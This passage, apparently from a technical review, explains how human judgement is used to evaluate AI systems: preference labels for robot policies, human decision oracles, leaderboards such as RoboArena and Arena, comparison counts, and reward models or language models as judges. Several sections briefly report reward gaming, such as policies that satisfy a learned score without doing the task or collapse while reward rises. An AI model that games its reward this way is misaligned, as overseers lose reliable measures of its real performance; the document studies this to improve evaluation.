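Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people who were not authors, with no option to call a tie. They trained a separate agent on each person's answers, so their results also reflect differences between labellers. Their simulated labeller preferred the clip whose actions an expert policy would be more likely to take, which is closer to judging decisions than to adding up rewards. The success rates in per cent, each with 50 comparisons, were:

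| Method | Button, simulated | Button, human | Door, simulated | Door, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 69 | 44.7 | 48 | 73.6 |
| *PAWS* | 82 | 56.2 | 65 | 86.0 |
| Gain | 13 | 11.5 | 17 | 12.4 |

In the *PAWS* row, the results with human labels are much worse than with simulated labels for pressing a button and much better for opening a door. The results of simple copying moved by about 25 points in the same directions, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the source of the labels. Measured by the gain over copying, which is a fairer comparison, human labels were slightly less useful on both tasks. The choice of method also mattered, since three of the five other methods that Taranovic and colleagues trained on the same human answers did worse than copying on the door task.

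### When labels contradict the benchmark

A much larger disagreement appears in two public datasets in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found that 60 per cent of the human labels in one dataset and 55 per cent in the other contradicted the benchmark's reward function. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

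Random answers contradict any reward function about half the time, so noise alone is a poor explanation for the 60 per cent figure. To reach it, people have to prefer the clip with the lower reward more often than not, unless the sample is small or someone swapped left and right when storing the answers. The 55 per cent figure is closer to what random answers would produce.

People could also have a consistent standard that differs from the benchmark's. Suppose the reward for each step measures how close the pen is to its target position. In the first clip, the pen starts almost in place and slips, earning 5, 4 and 3 points. In the second, it starts far away and the hand turns it steadily towards the target, earning 1, 2 and 3. The first clip has the higher benchmark score, 12 points to 6, but a person who judges how skilfully the hand moves would choose the second. A reward function may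 also include things that nobody can see in a video, like the motor forces that Christiano and colleagues removed from theirs.

The performance of the trained agents doesn't settle the question, because their training for this task included a term for copying the recorded actions. Yang and colleagues reached scores of 70 and 89 on the two datasets, which seem too high for worthless labels, but the agents could have done well without learning much from the labels. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, Yang and colleagues reversed a growing share of simulated labels, and performance dropped as the share approached half. This confirms that random labels are useless, but not that the pen labels are random.

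A direct test would be to have several people compare the same pairs. If they mostly agree but still contradict the benchmark, the benchmark's reward is a poor description of what people want from the hand, so an agent that learned their preferences perfectly would score low. If they agree only about half the time, an agent can learn little from the labels.

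## Using human judgement as the expected output in a test

When people and a benchmark disagree about how well a robot hand turned a pen, a tester has to decide which to use as the standard for judging the result. Software engineers call this standard an *oracle*. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) describes the *oracle problem* as a situation where checking a test result is extremely difficult or impossible.

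This problem is common when testing deep networks, because people mostly use them for tasks that nobody can reduce to a rule. Checking the output may also take specialist knowledge. For robots, Wan and colleagues add that sensors show only imperfectly whether a task succeeded, and that success comes in degrees. A robot may fold a towel neatly but knock over a cup while doing it.

Seca cites the view that the end user is the only possible oracle, though there are exceptions, such as artificial data whose creator already knows the right answer. When a network replaces a person's judgement, that judgement is the obvious standard for testing it.

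### The human decision oracle

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, turn this standard into a definition for networks that sort inputs into classes. The network f gives every possible label a score, and a *human decision oracle* H does the same. The network makes an error on input x when:

argmax f(x) ≠ argmax H(x)

Argmax picks the label with the highest score, so only the top answer counts in the test. A network that gives "malignant" 51 per cent and one that gives it 99 per cent both match the judgement of a doctor who calls the tumour malignant. The right person to ask depends on the task, such as a medical expert for a medical scan.

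Huang and colleagues do not account for labelling mistakes because they regard them as an irreducible part of the error in any classification problem. That keeps the definition simple, but it also treats the person as always right. If a doctor misreads a scan and the network reads it correctly, the definition counts the network's answer as the error.

The definition also has no place for a person who can't decide. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, let either side be undecided. The network counts as undecided unless its top label leads all the others by more than a set threshold. They start from an input on which the person and the network give the same definite answer, change it slightly, and compare the two answers again. For a handwritten 4, the possible results are:

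| Network's answer to the changed image | Person can't decide | Person still sees a 4 | Person sees another digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | No error | Uncertainty example | Uncertainty example |
| Still a 4 | Adversarial example | No error | Invariant example |
| Another digit | Adversarial example | Adversarial example | No error |

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the change is a stray pen mark that almost closes the top of the 4. The person still reads a 4. If the network now gives 9 a probability of 0.8, the image is an *adversarial example*, the usual name for an input altered slightly in a way that fools a network. If it instead gives 4 a probability of 0.48 and 9 a probability of 0.45, the lead of 0.03 is below the threshold, and the image is an *uncertainty example*.

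A longer mark closes the top, so the person sees a 9. If the network still classifies the image as a 4, it has missed a change that matters, and the image is an *invariant example*. At some length between the two marks, the person can't tell which digit it is. A network that confidently classifies that image as either a 4 or a 9 is wrong, since it matches the person's judgement only if its output is uncertain too.

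"No error" in this table means only that no obvious error can be inferred. In the bottom right cell, the network may have switched to a 7 while the person switched to a 9, which would be an error under Huang and colleagues' definition.

Xu and colleagues explain why indecision matters with the example of a driver who lets a network steer and expects it to hand back control only when necessary. The network puts the driver in danger if it carries on confidently when the driver would want to take over, or if it hands back control on an easy stretch of road, where the driver may have stopped paying attention.

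### Where the human answer comes from

Both definitions assume that someone knows what the person would answer for any input. In practice, a tester can record people's answers beforehand, assume that an answer also holds for similar inputs, or ask people during the test.

Stored labels are the usual choice. People label a set of inputs once, and a program can then check any number of networks against those labels within minutes. Stored labels are also useful for checking that a new network doesn't repeat mistakes that must never recur. Seca recommends keeping a hand-picked set of inputs for this purpose, because a new network can be better on average but worse on a particular kind of input.

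The labels cover only the inputs in the set, though, and Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, notes that collecting and labelling enough inputs takes a lot of manual work. A single label can also be too narrow. In Seca's example, both "bucket" and "oranges" are reasonable answers for a picture of a bucket full of oranges. If developers try hundreds of settings against the same labels, one will eventually do well by luck, so Seca advises keeping some data unseen for a final test.

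Testers can also use stored labels to check new inputs that are similar to the labelled ones. Huang and colleagues accept a test input if it lies within a fixed distance of a correctly labelled input, and they assume that a person would give both the same label. All the testing methods in their survey concerned this kind of robustness to small changes. In one of their examples, changing a single pixel made a network read a green traffic light as red, an error that testers can identify without asking a person to label the changed image.

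The mathematical distance between two images is a poor measure of how different they look to people. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 2.8 (the square root of the summed squared changes) and leaves the digit readable. Turning eight pixels from black to white also moves it about 2.8, but may be enough to turn a 4 into a 9. A limit on distance also leaves out large changes that shouldn't affect the output. Huang and colleagues describe a driving network that turned left instead of right when rain was added to the picture, although no human driver would change direction for that reason.

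A tester can state the rule about rain directly as a *metamorphic relation*, a property that should hold between the outputs for related inputs. Seca lists 21 such relations. They need no labels, but they only reveal inconsistency, so a network that always steers straight ahead passes the rain test.

Another way to avoid labelling is to run several networks on the same input and investigate where they disagree. Sekhon found that this missed errors that all the networks shared and flagged some correct outputs as errors. The networks may well share errors if the same experts built them with the same methods.

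Run-time human evaluation avoids these gaps in coverage because people can judge outputs that nobody foresaw. Wan and colleagues consider a human verdict the closest available label to what the task was meant to achieve. However, people must evaluate each new version of the network, and two testers who repeat the evaluation with different people may get different results.

### From right answers to comparisons

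Huang and colleagues' definition assumes a list of labels with one ranked highest. There is no such list for a birthday poem or for a robot told to clear a table. A good poem may share no lines with the one the judge had in mind.

A judge could mark each output as acceptable or not, but this doesn't show which of two acceptable outputs is better. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people scored each robot run from 0 to 100 for progress on the task and then said which of two runs they preferred. They regularly gave both runs the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot had moved more swiftly or confidently.

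With comparisons, the expected result is a preference rather than an output, and the test measures one system against another instead of against an absolute standard. A robot that fails nine times out of ten will usually beat one that always fails, even though it is still useless. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both preferences and progress scores.

Some human reactions take no extra effort to collect. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena and best known for comparing language models, launched a ranking for AI agents in June 2026 that also uses signs such as file downloads, retries and disapproval. But someone still has to write the rule that turns these signs into a score, which brings back the original difficulty. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the score for how well an agent takes correction initially measured only whether the agent fixed a mistake right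 after the user pointed it out. An agent that made no mistakes got no credit, so Arena had to change the rule in September.

### Three public evaluations

In RoboArena, evaluators at seven academic institutions test policies on real robot arms of the same type. When an evaluator requests policies, a central server picks two at random. The evaluator then arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from closely matching starting positions.

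Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, replaced real robots with simulations that a program builds from videos of real robots. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched two simulated runs side by side and chose the better one. Nobody has to put the objects back after each run, so comparisons are much easier to collect. But Jangir and colleagues compared the simulation with a real robot on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded and one failed, both in the simulation and on the real robot. That is too little evidence to show that the whole ranking would hold for real robots.

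On Arena, visitors type their own request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The table's count for text comes from Arena (2026) and is for 22 November.

| Evaluation | Comparisons | Systems | Average per system | Average per possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | 612 | 7 | 175 | 29 |
| RobotArena ∞ | 8,749 | 6 | 2,916 | 583 |
| Arena, text | 9,241,799 | 427 | 43,287 | 102 |

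### Running the evaluation

The tester first decides where the inputs come from, because the result holds only for inputs of that kind. Ideally, they are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. RoboArena lets evaluators choose the tasks, whereas a typical earlier test used 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy.

To find out which approach ranks policies better, Atreya and colleagues had the evaluators run the other five policies on every task too, for a total of 4,284 runs. They then ranked the policies by average progress over all these runs. The ranking from the 612 comparisons came closer to this reference than the ranking from the 17 fixed tasks. The test favoured RoboArena, since the reference came from the same tasks and partly from the same runs, but the result still shows that a short list of fixed tasks can be a poor guide to performance on the hundreds of tasks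 that evaluators think of themselves. However, letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle.

A ranking can also change because the inputs change. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary conversations with a single model into comparisons. The requests in these conversations are longer and harder, and more of them are about programming. Arena warned that adding these votes might shift scores slightly, although the models were the same.

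The judges shouldn't know which system produced which output. RoboArena's evaluators saw only the network addresses of the two policies. A language model may still mention its name in its answer, so Arena filters out votes where this happens.

The tester should also decide at random which output goes on the left. In the converted conversations, Arena found that voters favoured the model on the left. It corrected for this by adding a term b to the Bradley-Terry model:

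P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_left − S_right + b)))

If being shown on the left adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a model wins, the left one of two equally good models wins 52.5 per cent of the time. A tester who always put the new version on the left would mistake that for an improvement. Putting each version on the left equally often cancels the effect. Arena's voters also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Random placement doesn't correct this bias, so Arena added another term to account for it.

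Some judges don't pay attention. Jangir and colleagues accepted only people who judged at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly, which someone guessing at random would do about one time in 18. They also had people describe what each robot did before choosing, and found that written explanations made the answers more accurate. Arena has no entry test, but since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

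Judges should be able to call a tie, as the labellers could in 2017, and the tester has to decide how to count ties. Suppose the new version wins 10 of 100 comparisons, the old version wins 5, and 85 are ties. Leaving out the ties gives the new version a win rate of 67 per cent, while counting each tie as half a win gives 52.5 per cent. Jangir and colleagues recorded ties but left them out of the ranking. Leaving them out is reasonable for deciding which policy is better, but readers then can't see how rarely people notice a difference, so a report should also state the share of ties.

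### From votes to a ranking

If a test compares only two systems, the result is the win rate. To compare more, the tester fits the Bradley-Terry model as for a reward model, but with one score per system instead of one per clip. The scores allow comparisons between systems that have few or no direct votes against each other, which is true of many of the 90,951 possible pairs among Arena's 427 models. If one model usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the tester can use the scores to predict how the first would do against the third.

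The standard formula ignores the task, although the task affects how much a comparison reveals. If both policies nearly always succeed, the better one has little chance to show it. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort comparisons into a number of hidden task types and model the probability that policy A wins as:

P(A wins) = Σ ν × σ(θ_A + ψ_A − τ) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B − τ))

The sum runs over the task types. For each type, ν is its share of all comparisons and τ is its difficulty. A policy's general ability is θ, and ψ is the policy's particular strength or weakness on that type. The function σ turns a score into a probability. Each product can be read as the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A succeeds 95 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent, the product is 9.5 per cent. If A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, it is 42 per cent.

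The program estimates all these quantities from the preferences alone, without task descriptions. The resulting ranking was closer to the reference than the standard formula's.

A ranking also needs intervals that show how uncertain each score is, because without them a reader would take the order as established. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) for 21 December, one of the site's smaller rankings, had 52,096 votes on 178 models. The first-place model had only 179 votes. Its score was 1,503, give or take 47, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. The third-place model had 1,111 votes and a margin of error of 21 points, but could still have ranked as low as 37th.

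Jangir and colleagues calculated their intervals with a *robust* error estimate, which doesn't assume that the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. They treat the order of two policies as established if the policies' intervals do not overlap.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether people prefer a new version of a system to the old one. If the two are equally good, the new version's share of wins in n comparisons will vary around 50 per cent with a standard error of 0.5/√n. That share will fall more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent one time in 20, so a tester who accepts that risk of a false alarm can use 1.96 standard errors as the threshold.

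The test should also be likely to detect a real difference. Testers commonly ask for 80 per cent *power*, meaning that it succeeds four times out of five. If people really prefer the new version 55 per cent of the time, the number of comparisons needed is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

With 780 comparisons, the threshold is a win rate of 53.5 per cent, and a version whose true rate is 55 per cent will pass it about 80 per cent of the time. The number of comparisons needed varies widely with the size of the difference. The middle column below gives each difference on Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as in chess ratings.

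| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 50 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect the preference. On 22 November 2026, the top model on Arena's text ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the next one by 7 points, so people would prefer its answer about 51 times in 100. It led the tenth-placed model by 26 points, a win rate of 54 per cent. Arena has enough votes to measure such gaps, but few users would notice them.

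RoboArena collected 612 comparisons across seven policies, an average of 29 per pair. Detecting a win rate of 55 per cent between just two policies would take more than 612 comparisons. An average of 29 is enough to detect a win rate of about 75 per cent when each pair is analysed separately, although fitting all the pairs together does better. Atreya and colleagues found that the ranking was already good after 100 comparisons, which suggests that several of the policies differed a lot.

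The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. If one person gives all 780 answers, the result may reflect that person's taste, and 780 answers about ten requests are mostly evidence about those ten. The calculation also assumes that the tester fixes the number of comparisons in advance. Someone who checks after every few answers and stops as soon as the difference looks significant will get false alarms far more often than one time in 20.

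Comparing many systems also raises the number of human comparisons needed. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear to differ by chance. Seca mentions the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. With 21 tests, detecting a win rate of 55 per cent takes about 1,500 comparisons per pair instead of 780.

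A tester who leaves out ties needs more comparisons. If a third of all pairs end in a tie, the tester needs 1,170 comparisons to get 780 that count. Careless answers also increase the number needed, because they pull the win rate towards 50 per cent.

### Selective testing and unequal access

Companies use their place on Arena's ranking in advertising, and Arena is a business too, valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that the ranking favoured large companies, which could test many versions of a model privately before releasing one. Arena published a reply that disputes most of the claims one by one.

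The statistical part of the criticism is sound in principle. If a company tests 50 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that version was probably lucky, and its score is too high. Arena and its critics disagree about the size of this effect. Arena says the claimed gain of 100 points or more came from a simulation in which the critics chose the amount of random variation arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

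A rough calculation supports Arena's figure of 11 points. The best of 50 equal versions will, on average, score 2.25 standard errors too high. In the December 2025 ranking, 1,111 votes gave a margin of error of 21 points, which suggests a standard error of about 6.5 points at 3,000 votes. Picking the best of 50 would then add about 15 points. Arena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points is more than the 7 that separated the top two models in November 2026, so it could decide first place.

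New votes reduce the effect because they are cast after the choice. Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for every model tested anonymously before release. The label is a warning to readers and doesn't correct the score. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count, 2,000 new ones reduce an excess of 11 points to about 6.6. Ranking released models only on votes cast after their release would remove the excess, but the rankings would take longer to produce.

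Arena also argues that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best model. If the versions really differ, the chosen model is a real improvement, as measured by what Arena's visitors prefer.

Arena replies to the complaint about unequal access that any company may submit as many versions as it likes, as long as there is capacity, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It had tested nine unreleased models for the smaller company Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical objection, because equal rules still give a company with 50 versions more chances of a lucky score than a company with one.

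Several other points turn on how the critics counted or measured:

| Criticism, as Arena describes it | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Only 8.8% of the models are open | The figure is 40.9%; the critics left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download |
| The same model submitted twice can get clearly different scores | The scores were 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20, so the intervals overlap |
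| Training on Arena's data can improve results by 112% | The critics measured this on a fixed set of 500 items with an automatic judge, not on Arena |

The reply about repeated submissions is convincing, since a 15-point gap is well within those margins. The reply about training data is weaker, because it shows only that the 112 per cent figure doesn't apply to Arena's ranking. Companies with more of Arena's data could still have an advantage there.

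### Groups with opposite tastes

More votes make a ranking more precise, but they can't correct the assumption that one ranking suits everybody. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* with an example of six models. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 per cent rank them in exactly the opposite order. In every pair, the model the majority prefers wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as the majority's. A user in the minority who tries the top three will find only the three models they like least.

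Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population, made up of ten equally large groups, that produces the same 60–40 result for every pair. In this population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone ranks f fourth. The top three suit this population perfectly. A program given only the totals for each pair can't tell the two populations apart, so it can't detect the problem.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called *local stability*, which requires that, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the top k to all the models inside it. In the divided population, 40 per cent of users prefer f to the top three models, a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three violate the condition. Moving f into the top three would give the minority a model they like.

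Using data from LMArena, they found that the Bradley-Terry ranking can violate the condition in practice, and that their own method came much closer to meeting it. They can prove only a weaker guarantee, that for a chosen set of k models, at most about 16/k of users will prefer the same outside model to the whole set. For a top ten, 16/k is more than one, so the guarantee excludes nothing. The method did better than the guarantee in their experiments, which were partly synthetic.

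It also needs a different kind of data. The number of comparisons each user has to answer grows roughly in proportion to k, and the data has to record which answers came from the same person. The method also assumes that a user's answers follow one fixed order of preference. A visitor who asks Arena one question and leaves contributes very little to such a ranking.

Arena offers separate rankings by type of request, such as programming, law or medicine. These help when people disagree because they use the models for different things, but not when two lawyers send the same request and one wants a short answer while the other wants a thorough one.

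## Using the learned reward function in place of the human judge

Arena can rank hundreds of models because its visitors vote for free. Most testers have to find their own judges, and they need about 780 new comparisons each time they want to detect a 55 per cent preference for a new version. A reward model predicts how a person would judge an output, so it can score outputs nobody has looked at.

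Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so to compare two versions of a system, the tester runs both on the same prompts and counts how often the new version's output scores higher. To estimate a pass rate, the tester also needs a threshold score above which people usually find an output acceptable.

Replacing the human judge with the learned reward function is sound if the outputs resemble those that people compared to train it, and if its errors on such outputs have been measured. It stops being sound when the outputs were selected for high scores on that same reward function, or come from a network trained to score highly on it.

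### Availability and credibility

Wan and colleagues use two properties to compare about 150 ways of judging robots. *Availability* is how few resources a verdict requires, how early in a run it arrives and how often it can be requested. *Credibility* is how strong a high score is as evidence that the robot did the task.

| Judge | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and expensive | Closest to what the task is for, though people can be inconsistent |
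| A written rule, such as "the drawer is open" | Cheap if the necessary measurements exist | High where the rule captures the task |
| A learned model, such as a reward model | Cheap enough to score every step | Depends on how well it handles behaviour unlike its training data |
| A signal inside the policy, such as its own uncertainty | Almost free | Indirect, because it describes the policy and not the task |

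They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises. The comparison is qualitative, and written rules are a partial exception, since a good rule is both easy to apply and reliable. But people turn to reward models when they can't write such a rule.

How much credibility a score needs depends on its use. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses and order them by whether something is searching for the score's mistakes:

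| Use | Is anything searching for mistakes? | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing recordings to train on | No | The policy learns from a failure |
| Ranking policies or versions | No | The wrong version ships |
| Supplying the reward in training | Yes | The policy satisfies the score without doing the task |
| Allowing or blocking actions during operation | Yes | Damaged hardware |

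They consider average accuracy sufficient for choosing recordings and for ranking, because errors average out over many outputs. That is true only of errors unrelated to what the tester is comparing. If a reward model overrates long answers, it will favour whichever system writes longer answers, however many it scores. For training and for blocking actions, a single rare type of output that scores too high can make the judge useless, because the search will find it.

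### Agreement with people on fixed items

The usual check on an automatic judge is how often it agrees with people about the same outputs. This agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose people accept 800 of 1,000 outputs. One judge accepts those 800 and 100 of the 200 that people rejected. Another accepts only 700 of the 800 and none of the rest. Both agree with people 90 per cent of the time, but the first gives a pass rate of 90 per cent and the second 70 per cent.

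Wan and colleagues therefore recommend counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. They add that when the judge and a person disagree, the person may be wrong, and that studies rarely report how often the human reference is wrong. In one study they cite, large multimodal models acting as judges made crude mistakes, such as counting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

Studies often report the agreement rate without a confidence interval, although their samples range from a hundred clips to a few thousand runs. A rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 items and just over one point with 2,000.

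The rate also applies only to the kind of input in the sample. Wan and colleagues describe a judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded videos of robot tasks and videos of the same tasks from a learned simulator. A tester who uses a judge on simulated runs has to measure its errors on simulated runs.

### The quality of the policy it trains

Training with two judges that agree with people about equally often can produce very different policies. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained copies of the same policy with two different language models as judges. On three benchmarks, the judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

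Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind the judges' choices. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but give the sympathetic reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judge can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On one benchmark, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match the reference, against 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the tested models' reasons matched them. It also got the best results of all the models tested, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini.

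Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* when they trained a judge only on its final choices. Its accuracy on those choices rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but its accuracy on the separate criteria it listed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate judges were better. When judges and policies had four billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961.

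A larger language model, not people, rated these policies. It had been trained on Reddit votes and, like the immediate judges, answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some of their preferences. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

The most relevant test of a reward model meant for training is to train a policy with it, but this takes a lot of computation, and the result also depends on the policy, the algorithm and when training stops. With only one or two runs per reward model, a difference between them may be due to chance. A bad result doesn't show which errors caused it, and someone still has to judge the finished policy.

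*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive way to check whether to replace one reward model with another. The researcher samples about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and scores them with both models. If the answers whose scores rise most under the new model tend to be longer, training with that model will probably push the policy towards longer answers. The same calculation works for any other measurable trait. The researcher has to repeat it during training, because the relationship can change as the policy changes.

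### Behaviour on outputs made to score highly

The remaining check is to look for outputs that score highly and are nevertheless bad. A researcher can search for them directly or train a policy on the judge and examine what it produces. For the second approach, Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and last versions of the policy both with the judge used in training and with a panel of judges the policy never trained on:

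share of the gain that transfers = gain on the panel / gain on the training judge

If the pass rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent on the training judge and from 40 to 50 per cent on the panel, the share of the improvement confirmed by the panel is 10/40, or 0.25. A negative share means the panel rates the policy lower than before. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains alongside the share, because the share is unstable when the gain on the training judge is small.

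A search that finds nothing may have been too weak, and a panel that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots as the training judge. The failure rate in such a search can't replace the agreement rate on ordinary outputs, because the search looks for unusual ones. Robotics has no shared benchmark for this check yet, according to Wan and colleagues.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Most public benchmarks use fixed items. RewardBench, the first widely used one, tested whether reward models scored the better of two answers higher. By late 2024 it was no longer a good guide to the best models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used in training.

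*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. About 70 per cent of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations with real users. One of the six categories has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

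*Skill-RM* (2026) gives a language model a written procedure for judging, plus rubrics and checking tools it can call up when needed. The table combines results from *Skill-RM* with two from Malik and colleagues.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 2025 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 2026 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with the Skill-RM procedure | 85.0 |
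| The same, with extra evidence for each item | 86.0 |

Pasting general judging material into Qwen's prompt lowered its score to 77.7, so how the judge receives the material matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists results for 188 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated. Lai and colleagues report scores of around 90 for several models, but they tested on pairs of answers. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90 per cent of pairs would pick the best of four answers only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

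An average score can hide large differences between kinds of input. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9 on following precise instructions, against 64.1 for a Skywork reward model, but only 72.4 on safety, against Skywork's 96.7. Updating a judge can also unintentionally damage its other abilities. *VERA* (2026) reports that adapting an eight-billion-parameter judge to newer preference data cut its accuracy on safety items from 81 to 50 per cent.

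Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict results in use. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found a much weaker link. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, provided they came from the same family of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even high-scoring reward models often gave poor results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top model instead of using the model itself.

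A high score may also come from familiarity with the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested this on 154 items from another benchmark, JudgeBench. Each prompt asked for the letter of the answer to be repeated five times, which has no bearing on correctness. When Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, the score of a Skywork model trained on 40 million comparisons fell from 80.5 to 66.9 per cent, a loss of 21 items. Four other Skywork models each lost seven to nine items. This suggests that the first model had adapted to the benchmark's format, although Wang points out that it doesn't prove contamination.

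Newer benchmarks cover more specific needs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) addresses the problem of two lawyers who want different answers to the same request, and reports that its results are more closely linked to the quality of the resulting policy than those of other benchmarks. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers mixed text and images. Long-form RewardBench covers answers that a judge has to assess as whole documents, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

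For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports that its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.70 with how well they picked replies, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2's ranking. The reported significance levels imply a sample of about nine reward models, far too few to establish that 0.70 is better than 0.63. *PRMB* also measured performance by how closely the chosen replies resembled a counsellor's, but a good reply can differ from the one the counsellor wrote.

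A tester who wants to use the predicted probabilities needs a reward model that is *calibrated* as well as accurate. When a calibrated model gives predictions a 90 per cent chance of being right, about 90 per cent of them should be right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that better-calibrated reward models tended to score higher on RewardBench 2, but not reliably enough for the score to replace a separate check of calibration.

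### Language models as judges

A tester who has no reward model can give a general language model a request and two answers and ask which is better, or give it one answer and a rubric and ask for a score. This requires no comparisons for training, but the tester still needs human labels to check whether the model judges well.

In tests by Lai and colleagues, leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with human labels on 76 to 80 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 63 to 70 per cent in another. A model with only four billion parameters reached 73 and 60 per cent on the same datasets. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Suppose two people agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and each matches the majority view equally often. Even a judge that always gave the majority view would then match one person's labels only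 82 per cent of the time.

Tiwari (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people and two small language models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

| Measure | People | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | – | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.97 (between people) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
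| Average excess over human scores | – | 23 points | 9.5 points |

The model judges almost always gave the same scores when they repeated a judgement, but those scores were only weakly related to the human ones. The human judges gave nearly identical scores, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. However, the model judges were small, and the answers they scored came from a very weak model with 124 million parameters, so larger judges may do much better on ordinary answers.

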